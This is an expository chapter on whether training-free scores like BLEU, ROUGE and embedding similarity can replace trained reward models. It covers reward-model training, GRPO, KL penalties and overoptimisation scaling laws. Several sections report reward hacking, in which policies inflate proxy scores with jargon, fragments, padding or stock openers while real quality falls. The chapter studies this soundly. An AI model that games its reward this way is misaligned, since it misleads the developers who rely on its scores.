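# When Cheap Training-Free Proxies Can Substitute for Trained Reward Models

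## What a reward model does and what a cheap proxy would have to replace

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how well people would like the answer. Developers of language models use that number to judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether a summary is clear or advice is useful. The model that writes the answers is called the policy, and developers use the reward model's scores to decide which of the policy's answers to keep or encourage.

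Building a reward model is expensive, mainly because people must compare many answers. A training-free proxy is a score that replaces the reward model without new training for the task. It might count the words an answer shares with a good answer, or measure the policy's confidence during generation. Some proxies have done about as well as a trained reward model, but others have made the policy worse while their scores kept rising.

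### Learning a score from comparisons

To train a reward model, developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual way of turning such choices into a score. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

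P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. Training minimises −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the network scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. Most of the correction therefore goes to pairs that the network ranks wrongly.

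The simplest test of the result is pairwise agreement, the share of new answer pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Random guessing scores 50%. A perfect score is out of reach because people disagree with each other. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) puts the disagreement in real annotation at about 25%.

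A proxy would avoid the cost of the data used to train a reward model. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never makes it into a final model.

### Three uses of the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't require retraining the policy, so it also works on models that outsiders can query but not modify.

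Developers also use the score to filter training data, a procedure usually called rejection sampling. The policy writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers train the policy to imitate the best ones through ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. Keeping the best overall requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure because it only compares answers to the same prompt. Many training-free proxies have the same weakness. Word overlap, for example, tends to be higher on prompts with short, predictable answers.

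The most demanding use is reinforcement learning, where the policy writes answers, receives scores, and changes its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Several experiments with cheap proxies use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. GRPO samples a group of G answers to one prompt, scores each, and computes for answer i an advantage:

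A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, and it caps how much any one step gains by moving further. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

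Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. A proxy's scores can therefore be on any scale and need not be comparable across prompts. The proxy only has to order and space the answers within a group. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it amplifies tiny differences, including noise, when a proxy gives the answers nearly equal scores. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, namely −0.58 three times and 1.73 once. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division for a related reason.

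Reinforcement learning can carry a policy a long way from where it began, and the usual restraint is a KL penalty. In its basic form it reduces the reward:

reward used in training = r(answer) − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its original state. It is the average, over answers the policy now writes, of the natural logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its original probability. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to the average. A policy that has not moved has a divergence of zero. The coefficient λ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Standard GRPO puts this penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, and some recent work omits it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it for mathematics problems, with a rule-based checker as the reward. Omitting the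 penalty is easier to justify with a checker than with a makeshift score that the policy may learn to exploit.

### What is free and what is not

A proxy is "training-free" if its user doesn't have to train anything, but its score can still depend on earlier training or human work. A person or a stronger model has to write a reference answer, which is a good answer used as the standard of comparison. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, learned what counts as similar from training data. A toxicity classifier learned from comments that people had labelled. Even the policy's confidence in its own answer reflects its pretraining, and often an earlier round of preference training too. A public reward model used as downloaded also needs no new training, but it was trained on preference judgements, so it counts here as a trained reward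 model rather than a proxy.

The seven proxies in the chapters that follow differ most usefully in where their information comes from.

| Source of information | Proxies | What somebody has already paid for |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | Word overlap; embedding similarity; likelihood of a known answer | A good answer for every prompt, and for embedding similarity an embedding model as well |
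| Another pretrained model | Image-text similarity; toxicity classifiers and prompted judges | That model's training data and labels |
| The policy itself | Confidence scores; agreement among its own answers | The policy's earlier training |

The source of a proxy's score suggests where to look for errors. A score based on a reference answer will be too low for a good answer that differs from the reference. Unlike other proxies, it also has to be compared with SFT, because anyone who has reference answers can train on them directly. A score from another model has that model's systematic errors, and a policy has thousands of chances to find them during training. A score from the policy itself adds no outside information, so an error that the policy makes confidently and consistently gets the highest score.

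The categories can mix, and a proxy can also supplement a reward model rather than replace it. Jinnai and colleagues took up to 128 answers to each prompt and used an off-the-shelf embedding model to measure how similar each answer was to the others. They then added this similarity to a trained reward model's score, which favours answers that are both high-scoring and typical of the policy. Across a wide range of settings on two standard datasets, choosing by this sum gave better answers than choosing by the reward model's score alone. The similarity measure needed no training, but its weight had to be tuned against a stronger reward model.

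### Three standards of substitution

The claim that a proxy "can replace" a reward model may mean several things, and they are not equally hard to satisfy.

At a minimum, the proxy must agree with people on fixed pairs of answers about as often as the reward model does. Anyone with a file of past comparisons can check this in an afternoon, without a training run. The check is limited because the answers in the file came from an earlier model that was not optimized to score well on the proxy.

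Under a stricter standard, training with the proxy must produce a policy as good as one trained with the reward model for the same amount of time. The proxy has to rank the policy's answers as the policy changes, and the resulting policy is judged by people or by checking whether its answers are correct. BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, has met this standard in experiments described in the next chapter. Agreement on fixed pairs only imperfectly predicts whether a proxy will meet it, because some of a proxy's errors cancel out over many prompts while others add up.

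The strictest standard is that the proxy stay reliable under longer optimisation, with more samples or more training steps. A proxy can fail this standard even when its pairwise agreement is high. Suppose a proxy ranks every answer perfectly, except that one answer in a hundred contains a worthless feature that earns it the top score. On random pairs, the flaw matters only when exactly one of the two answers has the feature, which happens about 2% of the time, so pairwise agreement is still 98%. Under best-of-n, a flawed answer wins whenever the sample contains one. This happens 15% of the time with n = 16, 63% with n = 100, and 95% with n = 300.

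Reinforcement learning can find such a feature much faster, since each success makes the next one more likely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a GRPO run on legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, the answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4. The KL divergence at step 45 was less than 0.01, so monitoring it would have given almost no warning.

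### Trained reward models fail under pressure too

That was an example of reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Researchers usually call it overoptimisation when they treat it as a matter of degree, with harm that sets in as optimisation increases. Reward hacking is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

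Trained reward models are just as much proxies in this sense. They learn from a limited set of comparisons and pick up accidental patterns in it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Jinnai and colleagues cite an experiment in which 25% of the annotators' labels were wrong, the realistic rate of disagreement. Best-of-n with the resulting reward model got worse once n passed 16. In their own tests, where the reward model had little training data, the decline began beyond n = 32.

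The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people judge every stage of every run would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth, which is called the gold reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

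The gold score went up and then came down. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α is how much real improvement initial optimisation produces, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples, and the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β).

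Taking made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25 puts the peak at d = 2, with a gain of 1:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples. Continuing to 60,000 would leave the user about as well off as stopping at four, although the reward model's own score would keep rising. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to four times the KL divergence. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization before they failed. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

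Results on individual prompts are less regular than the averages. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single sample, the policy rambled about mussels. The small reward model's highest-scoring answer out of 10 was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model stood in for the truth but was itself fallible, and the study could not capture any gap between its scores and what people want.

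Two further results affect what a proxy should be compared against. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance, so a team with very little preference data may have no useful reward model to compare against. The KL penalty kept the policy from drifting further but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so its effect was similar to stopping training early. The researchers warned that this could depend on their settings, and later evidence is more favourable to the penalty. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with the penalty stayed stable at a learning rate of 1e-6, while a method without it overoptimised rapidly on a 2.8-billion-parameter model at any rate above 1e-7.

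The general pattern has held up better than any specific formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in d fit about equally well.

What the 2022 study left open was how the height of the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a newer version of the same set-up. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The researchers then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that in a simplified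 model the gain in gold reward can never exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of gold rewards among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly intuitive. M comparisons say something about at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the data, extra optimisation has no more information to work with.

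The experiments supported this. For the smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its very slow growth. Ignoring constants, the law implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times the data, raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The study used no human labels and no policy training. The closest it came to training a policy was reweighting sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

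Because reward models improve slowly with more data, a proxy that matches one trained on a modest preference dataset is not far behind one trained on an enormous dataset. But this also makes collecting a modest dataset a serious alternative to using a proxy, so a team should estimate what that would cost before settling for word overlap.

The reward model that a proxy is compared with also has a peak, beyond which further optimisation lowers the true reward. A study that requires a proxy to match a perfect judge will therefore reject everything, including reward models. A useful test applies both scorers to the same policy and prompts, and measures the results with an independent gold reward. It should also try more than one amount of optimisation, since a proxy that beats the reward model at n = 8 may lose to it at n = 200. For best-of-n, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved in *Inference-Time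 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so a small set of answers with both proxy and true scores is enough to estimate the best n for each scorer.

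## Word overlap with a reference answer

Counting the words an answer shares with a good reference answer takes less compute than any other way of scoring it. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, the best-known score of this kind, in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. Researchers have long considered it unsuitable for open-ended writing, since two good answers to the same request may share almost no phrases. But *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used it in place of a reward model, and the resulting policies were nearly as good as those trained with one. Other groups have since had less success with it, and SFT on the same reference answers often works at least as well.

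### Calculating BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. The precision p(n) is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer. The score multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × exp((log p(1) + log p(2) + log p(3) + log p(4)) / 4)

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the numbers of words in the answer and the reference. Without this penalty, a fragment copied from the reference would get a perfect score. A matching n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating it more often doesn't raise the score. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

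Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the reference answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney", which has eight words. Ignoring punctuation, two answers score as follows:

| | "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | "The capital of Australia is Sydney, not Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Matching pairs | 5 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
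| Matching triples | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |
| Matching runs of four | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Geometric mean | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(1 − 8/6) = 0.72 | 1.00 |
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The correct answer scores highest, but the false one still scores well because it only swaps two words. "Canberra is the capital" is also correct, but it scores zero because it has one matching pair and no matching triples. Chang and colleagues smooth the precisions to avoid exact zeros, but this answer would still score below the false one.

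ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries, is based on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the answer. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Researchers often average recall with precision. The three answers about Australia score 0.86, 0.75 and 0.33 on that version of ROUGE-L.

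Both scores require a reference answer for every prompt, so they can't be used for best-of-n on a user's new question, which has none. They are only useful for filtering training data and for reinforcement learning.

### Higher scores, worse summaries

Older results from training on overlap scores are poor. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a recurrent neural network to imitate reference summaries of news articles, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L rose from 35.5 to 39.1, but human ratings fell. Five people rated each summary for 100 articles from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 6.76 to 4.18 for readability and from 7.14 to 6.32 for relevance.

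One summary of a Formula One report began in whole sentences but ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the summary from the model trained only by imitation scored 41.6. The fragments probably raised the score because each contained a few words likely to be in the reference, and ROUGE-1 does not require complete sentences. Rewarding ROUGE-2 instead produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

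Paulus and colleagues fixed this by adding the imitation loss back in:

mixed loss = γ × reinforcement loss + (1 − γ) × imitation loss

They set γ to 0.9984, mainly because the two losses have different scales. ROUGE-L dropped to 36.9, still above the starting point, while readability rose to 7.04 and relevance to 7.45, the highest scores of the three models. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the same mixture in all its reinforcement learning experiments to keep the summaries readable. The imitation term kept the policy close to ordinary language, much as a KL penalty does today.

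### Agreement on fixed pairs

Chang and colleagues first measured pairwise agreement. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two models' answers. They left out ties and very short or long texts, sampled 900 pairs, and kept 889 after dropping prompts that some of the reference-writing models refused to answer.

With five reference answers per prompt, the answer people preferred had the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of pairs. Always choosing the longer answer matched human preferences in 65.1% of pairs, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters matched them in 76.7%. For a 27-billion-parameter reward model, the paper reports 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results section. The higher figure is more plausible because it places the larger model above the smaller one, as on the RewardBench leaderboard.

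BLEU therefore trails the larger reward model by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. With 889 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so we can't conclude much from a gap of that size. The comparison with the length rule is more informative. BLEU beats the rule by 9.1 points and the larger reward model beats it by 10.5 or 12.5, so BLEU achieves 73% to 87% of the reward model's advantage.

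This result depends heavily on which model writes the references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%. With one from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has only half a billion parameters, agreement was 60.9%. That is worse than choosing the longer answer. The formula and the answer pairs were the same, so the difference must have come from the references. Using five good references instead of one added only about two points.

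Reference length explains some of this. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, gave only 69.5% agreement. They were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference models, the correlation between agreement and the difference in length was −0.78. When the reference is much longer than both answers, the brevity penalty can dominate the score.

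Overlap with a good reference can still reflect more than wording, because the shared n-grams can include the facts and format the user asked for. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion. Of the two answers, the one with matching headings and the number 6.1 had a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other had 0.10.

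Chang and colleagues also sorted 18,219 pairs by subject and used Claude's answers as references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing (about 4,200 pairs) and code (about 2,100). It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning (about 3,000), where equivalent expressions may look different and a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single digit. BLEU's method of splitting text into words also works poorly for equations and for languages that don't put spaces between words.

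Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, gave higher agreement than either alone, so their mistakes are at least partly different. The improvement didn't carry over to training, where the combined reward led to an average benchmark score of 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone.

### Training with BLEU as the reward

For the training experiments, Chang and colleagues assembled 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, with reference answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of instruction data. They ran the base model on all 50,000 and kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They trained three models on these prompts for one pass using GRPO, with eight answers per prompt. The Llama model first needed SFT on the full 50,000 to learn to respond to instructions.

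Four benchmarks served as the gold reward, with GPT-4.1-mini judging the answers. The averages were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

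BLEU produced 89% of the reward model's improvement on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, but one pass of SFT beat both. For the larger Qwen model, all of the gap came from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. BLEU scored 70.8 on it and the reward model scored 76.8, but they were less than a point apart on the other three benchmarks. Their scores were also close on creative tasks, where a single reference might seem most restrictive, with 66.7 for BLEU and 67.2 for the reward model.

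The random-reward runs were a necessary control because random rewards have improved Qwen models' math scores in other experiments. Random rewards hardly helped the larger model here and made the smaller one worse, so BLEU's gains must come from the information in the score.

The choice of prompts mattered a lot. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B, Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU on 1,000 prompts at a time. The hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, randomly chosen ones 40.7, and the easiest 33.4, which is below the untrained model. This is probably because the base model often misses the task altogether on the hardest prompts. Asked for headlines about renewable energy, it produced an exercise about counting fruit, with some Korean mixed in. Word overlap easily separates that from an answer on the right subject, but it is less useful for choosing between two decent answers. Prompt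 selection mattered less with the reward model. Training with the reward model on the prompts it had scored lowest gave 45.8 on the larger Qwen model, almost the same as before.

Selecting hard prompts also requires references for the whole pool, ten times as many as the training uses. This is cheap if the references already exist. Having four commercial models answer all 50,000 prompts cost about $350, compared with Lambert's figure of $500,000 for a small preference-data contract.

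High agreement on fixed pairs only weakly predicted which references would work best in training. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, training with references from o4-mini led to an average score of 42.9, compared with 42.4 for Claude and 41.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini's references led to 34.6, so training with them accomplished almost nothing. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between agreement and training results and call it moderately strong, but with only five reference models it is indistinguishable from chance. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens (word fragments), while training answers were limited to 512, so the policy may have been unable to write anything long enough to resemble them.

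### Speed, factual accuracy and human judgement

A fast implementation of BLEU took 0.0008 seconds to score one answer, and the 8-billion-parameter reward model took 0.0393 seconds, nearly 50 times as long. However, generating answers takes up most of each training step, so faster scoring reduces the total time only slightly. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a complete step took 122.4 seconds with BLEU and 131.6 seconds with a reward model, a saving of 7%. BLEU's larger advantages are that it needs no preference data and avoids the memory use of a second large model.

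Chang and colleagues checked factual accuracy with VeriScore, which automatically extracts claims from an answer and looks for support on the web. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with a measure of whether there are enough of them. On LongFact, the BLEU-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.0 and the reward-model version 87.0. The scores were 54.2 and 50.5 on questions for historians, and 60.5 and 60.7 on FreshQA, a set of short factual questions. BLEU's leads on the first two sets are small, and VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU, reward-model and SFT versions all named Kane Tanaka and gave three different wrong birth dates.

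The human evaluation is weaker evidence. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Both were co-authors of the paper, but they hadn't designed the task or seen any outputs beforehand, and they didn't know which model wrote each answer. One judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

These percentages count ties as wins for BLEU. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in 57 cases, and the other 63 were BLEU wins or ties. If more than six of those were ties, this annotator preferred the reward model more often than BLEU. Agreement between the annotators was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a preference (zero is chance and one is perfect agreement). The results make a severe loss of quality unlikely, but the evaluation is too small to establish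 that the two policies are equally good.

### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

SFT on the same references is the obvious alternative to BLEU. In the main comparison, SFT made only one pass over the 5,000 prompts, with far fewer updates than GRPO. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for the same 1,250 steps as GRPO, it beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and 3.9 on the smaller one, and tied it on Llama. It also matched or beat the reward model on all three.

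SFT also doesn't require generating eight answers to every prompt. The paper notes that no comparison between the two methods is completely fair, because they learn in different ways. Even so, its results don't show that a team with good references needs reinforcement learning to benefit from them.

Jiang and colleagues found a larger advantage for SFT. They trained on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini, and their reward model led the RewardBench leaderboard in September 2025. Their averages over five instruction-following benchmarks come from three runs of each method:

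| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| SFT on the same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |

BLEU achieved about three quarters of the reward model's improvement on the two Qwen models. It made Llama, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, slightly worse. SFT on the same references improved Llama, so the references contained useful information that the model didn't learn from BLEU scores.

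Jiang and colleagues didn't replicate Chang and colleagues' experiment exactly. They included BLEU as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to make it perform as well as possible. They also didn't select hard prompts, which had improved results by 4.6 points over random prompts in Chang and colleagues' small test. But a team that wants to replace a reward model with BLEU would have to know about that selection step, and the improvement may not carry over to models that already follow instructions well.

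They attribute BLEU's weakness to the equal importance it gives every word. Their own reward uses a language model to pick out key terms, about 15% of the reference, and checks whether the policy's answer contains them in the same order. It also checks measurable features such as length and formatting. The three models averaged 31.1, 39.8 and 46.3 with this reward, better than with the reward model. Preparing the data cost about $21. If that result holds up, BLEU's problem is how it compares texts, and references are still a good basis for a reward.

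Results differ when the references are poor. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with *BLEUBERI*, used ROUGE-L as the reward. Many of its references were casual Reddit answers or the output of an older OpenAI model. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4's rating of the 3-billion-parameter policy fell from 3.59 before training to 3.37 after. Four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 prompts, and their rating went from 3.21 to 3.31, essentially no change. SFT on these references did much worse, with a human rating of 1.93. SFT teaches the policy to imitate everything in a reference, including its faults, whereas the overlap reward had barely changed the policy.

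### Gaming the overlap score

An overlap score is easiest to game when it measures only recall. Jiang and colleagues tried rewarding the percentage of key terms that appeared anywhere in an answer. The policy learned to write at great length to include more of them, and its benchmark average was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the order-sensitive version. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that writes critiques of answers. When rewarded for covering the points in human critiques, the model produced far too many. A reward that also accounted for precision worked for longer, but eventually the model began repeating the same critique.

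BLEU's precision term penalizes padding. Doubling an answer's length without adding matches roughly halves each of the four precisions, and so halves the score. A reward model has no such built-in penalty. In Li and colleagues' experiment, word overlap was the safer reward against padding. The policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter reward model was writing maximum-length answers by step 60 and averaged 710 words in the final evaluation, while the ROUGE-L policy averaged 182 words, close to the 194 it started with. GPT-4 gave the long answers the highest average rating of any trained policy, but the human raters put them at 2.55, below the untrained model.

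Word-overlap rewards can still miss small habits. The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 52% (3B) and 27% (7B) of their answers with "Certainly!", a word that appears in fewer than 1% of the references. One unmatched word hardly changes the BLEU score of a long answer. Reward-model training had a similar effect with "Sure!", so GRPO probably amplified an existing tendency in Qwen. In Li and colleagues' study, ROUGE-L training also raised the policy's share of repeated word pairs from 4.7% to 8.6%.

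Unlike the 2017 summariser, none of these modern policies broke down into fragments. Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms, but they didn't test these explanations separately. Li and colleagues' results suggest that references matter least for readability, because their policy remained readable with poor ones. A pretrained model with billions of parameters already writes fluent sentences, and a short GRPO run doesn't change the model much.

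How long this would last is unknown, because Chang and colleagues trained for a single pass and say they didn't explore training time. The only hint comes from their two prompt sets, where BLEU averaged 45.3 with 1,000 hard prompts and 44.6 with 5,000, while the reward model went from 44.1 to 45.9. These differences could be noise, but they give no sign that BLEU benefits from further optimisation.

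### Preferences imported with the references

A more basic objection to calling BLEU a substitute for a reward model is that a policy that learns to resemble answers from Claude or GPT-4o may be learning indirectly from someone else's reward model. Anthropic and OpenAI trained these models on human preferences, so the answers already reflect those preferences.

Some evidence suggests that good references contain much of what a policy could learn from a reward model. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, found that SFT on answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, worked better than preference training with a strong reward model. They then had the policy judge pairs of its own answers using the reference, and trained it on those judgements. This improved the policy further and worked better than using BLEU as the training signal.

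The drop to 60.9% agreement with references from the half-billion-parameter model is only ambiguous further evidence, because that model's developers had also trained it to follow instructions and suit users. Its answers make poor references mainly because it knows less and makes more mistakes. Much of what a strong model contributes may therefore be knowledge and competence, which a reward model doesn't supply.

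About 45% of the Tulu 3 references in Chang and colleagues' pool were written by people, and training with this mixture gave the best result of any set they tried, 45.3 compared with 42.9 for the best purely synthetic set. Overlap rewards evidently don't need references that come entirely from the newest commercial models. But this is only a partial test of human references, because most of the other references in the mixture came from models such as ChatGPT, and the researchers didn't train on the human-written ones alone. Human-written references also reflect their writers' preferences.

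Where the preferences came from may not matter to a team building a small model, because good references are cheap and the team doesn't have to collect its own comparisons. The source does matter to a developer whose policy is already as good as any available reference model, or who wants the policy to behave differently from existing models, for instance by refusing fewer requests. That developer would have to pay people to write the references, and good answers to complex requests can cost more than preference judgements.

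## Embedding similarity to a reference answer

BLEU penalises a correct answer that uses different words from the reference. Embedding similarity seems a better way to use the same references, because an embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together, so "inexpensive automobile" can score well against "cheap car". In some experiments, training on embedding similarity has produced policies about as good as those trained on preference data, but in others the policy got worse while its similarity score rose. The typical error is a high score for an answer that repeats most of the reference but changes a crucial fact.

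### Cosine similarity and BERTScore

We can picture a text's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. Suppose each text has only two numbers and the reference is (3, 4). An answer at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (5, 0) has 15/25, or 0.60. An answer at (6, 8) has the maximum similarity of 1 because it points in the same direction as the reference, and length doesn't affect the result.

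This method reduces a whole answer to a single arrow. BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives every token its own embedding, which also depends on the surrounding words. To compute recall, it finds the most similar token in the answer for each token in the reference, then averages those similarities. Precision works the same way in the other direction, and F1 combines the two. With made-up similarities, the reference "cheap car" and the answer "an inexpensive automobile" might look like this:

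| | an | inexpensive | automobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Recall is the average of the highest number in each row, 0.85. Precision is the average of the highest number in each column, 0.63, and F1 is 0.73. The two phrases share no words, so BLEU and ROUGE would count no matches. But recall tends to rise with the length of the answer, because a longer answer gives each reference token more chances of a close match.

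### Subtracting a baseline

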